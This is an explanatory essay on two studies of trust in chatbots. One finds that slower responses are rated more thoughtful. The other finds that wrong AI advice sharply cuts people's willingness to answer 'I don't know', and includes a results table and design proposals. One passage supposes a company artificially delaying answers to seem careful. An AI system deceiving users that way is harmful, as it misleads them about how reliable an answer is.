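NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* summarizes an experiment in which Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov of New York University tested how the wait for an answer affects people's opinion of a chatbot. They asked 240 people to do ordinary office tasks with a chatbot set to respond after two, nine or twenty seconds. Some tasks involved creating something, such as brainstorming or drafting a text, and others involved getting advice, such as evaluating a decision.

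People who got answers after two seconds rated them less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, although the AI was the same. Many of those who waited took the pause to mean that the system was "thinking". Tan and Nov attribute this to a habit carried over from conversation, where a quick reply can seem impulsive and a pause suggests reflection.

Waiting twenty seconds rather than two did not significantly change how many prompts people sent or how much text they copied. The type of task made a clear difference, with more back and forth on creative work. The copying result is somewhat reassuring, because people who trusted the slower answers more might have copied more of them, but copying a draft is a weak test of trust. The ratings concerned thoughtfulness and usefulness, so the experiment does not show whether a longer wait makes people more likely to believe a false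 statement.

### What a long wait indicates

If people read a pause as a sign of care, a company could make its assistant seem better by delaying finished answers, although a delay without further computation does not reduce errors. A busy server or slow connection could create the same impression unintentionally.

A long wait can be a sign that the answer is wrong, even when the model is actually thinking, which is why Zellinger and Thomson's system handed the questions with the longest reasoning traces to a person. When a user compares an assistant's answers to two different questions, they should therefore often trust the slower one less. The extra thinking may still have improved that answer, but the user can't compare it with the one the model would have given sooner.

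NYU Tandon asks whether companies should tell users when they manage response times to shape perception. The case for telling them is strong, because users can't work out the cause of a delay themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, with GPT-5.5, ChatGPT did not always show a reasoning trace when Instant passed a message to the reasoning model and the reasoning was brief. Gemini returns only the final output to developers unless they ask for summaries of the reasoning. Users can also no longer assume that thinking is over when an answer starts, since OpenAI says that GPT-6 may begin its response in ChatGPT and continue thinking before it adds more detail.

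Developers already have some of the information they need for a useful notice. Anthropic and Google both report how many tokens of each response went to thinking, so developers can distinguish computation from an idle wait. A message that gives only the time, such as "Thought for 20 seconds", might still make the response seem more careful. A more informative message would include what the model did in that time, for example that it searched four web pages, or that it considered two dates and could not decide between them.

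### AI advice and people's willingness to say "I don't know"

Misplaced trust would do less harm if users noticed when neither they nor the assistant knew the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

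In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the test with saved wrong answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In each cell below, the first figure is for people without AI and the second for people with it. The wrong-answer rates follow from the rates of right answers and declining.

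| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3, no money | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| Experiment 3, money | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| Experiment 4, no money | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 87% |
| Experiment 4, money | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| Experiment 5, no money | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| Experiment 5, money | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

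In the last experiment without money, AI advice raised the wrong-answer rate by 54 points, 34 from fewer refusals and 20 from fewer right answers. Some people evidently gave the AI's answer instead of a right one they knew or would have guessed.

The drop in refusals is less surprising where no money was involved. Those participants lost nothing by answering wrong, so they had no reason to leave a question blank, and the AI gave them an easy way to fill it in. The researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as declining, and some of those may reflect boredom rather than judgment. The drop is harder to explain where money was involved, because the payment rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above one half. With AI advice in the last experiment, people would have lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about four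 cents without it and nothing if they had declined them all.

Confidence ratings from the third experiment may explain why people kept answering. Without AI or money at stake, participants' confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 and they got 28% right, so they judged themselves fairly well. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%. People who had AI and stood to lose money were hardly less confident, averaging 73.5, and got 17% right. Answering was a sensible bet at that level of confidence, but the AI's answers had raised their confidence without good reason.

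Money made people more careful about using the AI. In the third experiment they consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in the fourth on 4.5 instead of 5.3. They also got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no such interaction in any of the three experiments.

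They argue that relying on the AI can't be sensible delegation, since its answers were nearly always wrong. But the decision to rely on it may still have been sensible, because people presumably judged the AI by their general experience of such tools, which are right about many films. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly. The experiments therefore show what happens when an assistant is wrong and gives no sign of it. With an assistant that was usually right, declining less often could be an improvement.

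### Why the model's own refusals matter more

The penalty for a wrong answer in the decision rule depends on what users do with the answer. With a penalty of four, the threshold for answering is 0.8. If users noticed half the mistakes and ignored them without harm, the effective penalty would be two and the threshold would fall to 0.67. The results with film questions suggest that designers should not count on users to catch mistakes. People rarely answered "I don't know" when the AI offered a wrong answer, so the model may have to be the one to decline.

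The last experiment gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If people responded to a refusal from the AI as they did to having no AI, they would give 38 wrong answers per hundred questions like these instead of 92. This is only an assumption, because none of the five experiments included an AI that declined to answer. A refusal might also warn people that the question is hard, which would lower the number further, or send them to another source.

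### Making users pause

Designers can also slow down the user instead of the model. NYU Tandon uses the term "positive friction" for deliberate slowdowns meant to encourage reflection. In Tan and Nov's experiment, people behaved much the same after a twenty-second delay as after a two-second one, and thought more highly of the answers after the longer delay, so these delays are not promising as positive friction. People have nothing to check during a blank wait, and it gives them no reason to doubt the answer.

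The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues contain two milder forms of friction. In the first four, people had to request the AI's advice, while in the fifth it appeared automatically. Having to ask made little difference. With no money at stake, people with AI declined 2% of questions when they had to ask and 1% when they did not. The second form was a reminder of the payment rule next to every question, whereas the third experiment stated the rule only once, at the start. Among people with both AI and money at stake, refusals were 8% with the reminders and 2% without. But the experiment with reminders also dropped the confidence ratings, and those ratings may have encouraged guessing. In all five experiments, people could read the AI's answer before entering their own. A stricter pause would have them write down an answer, or "I don't know", before the advice appears.
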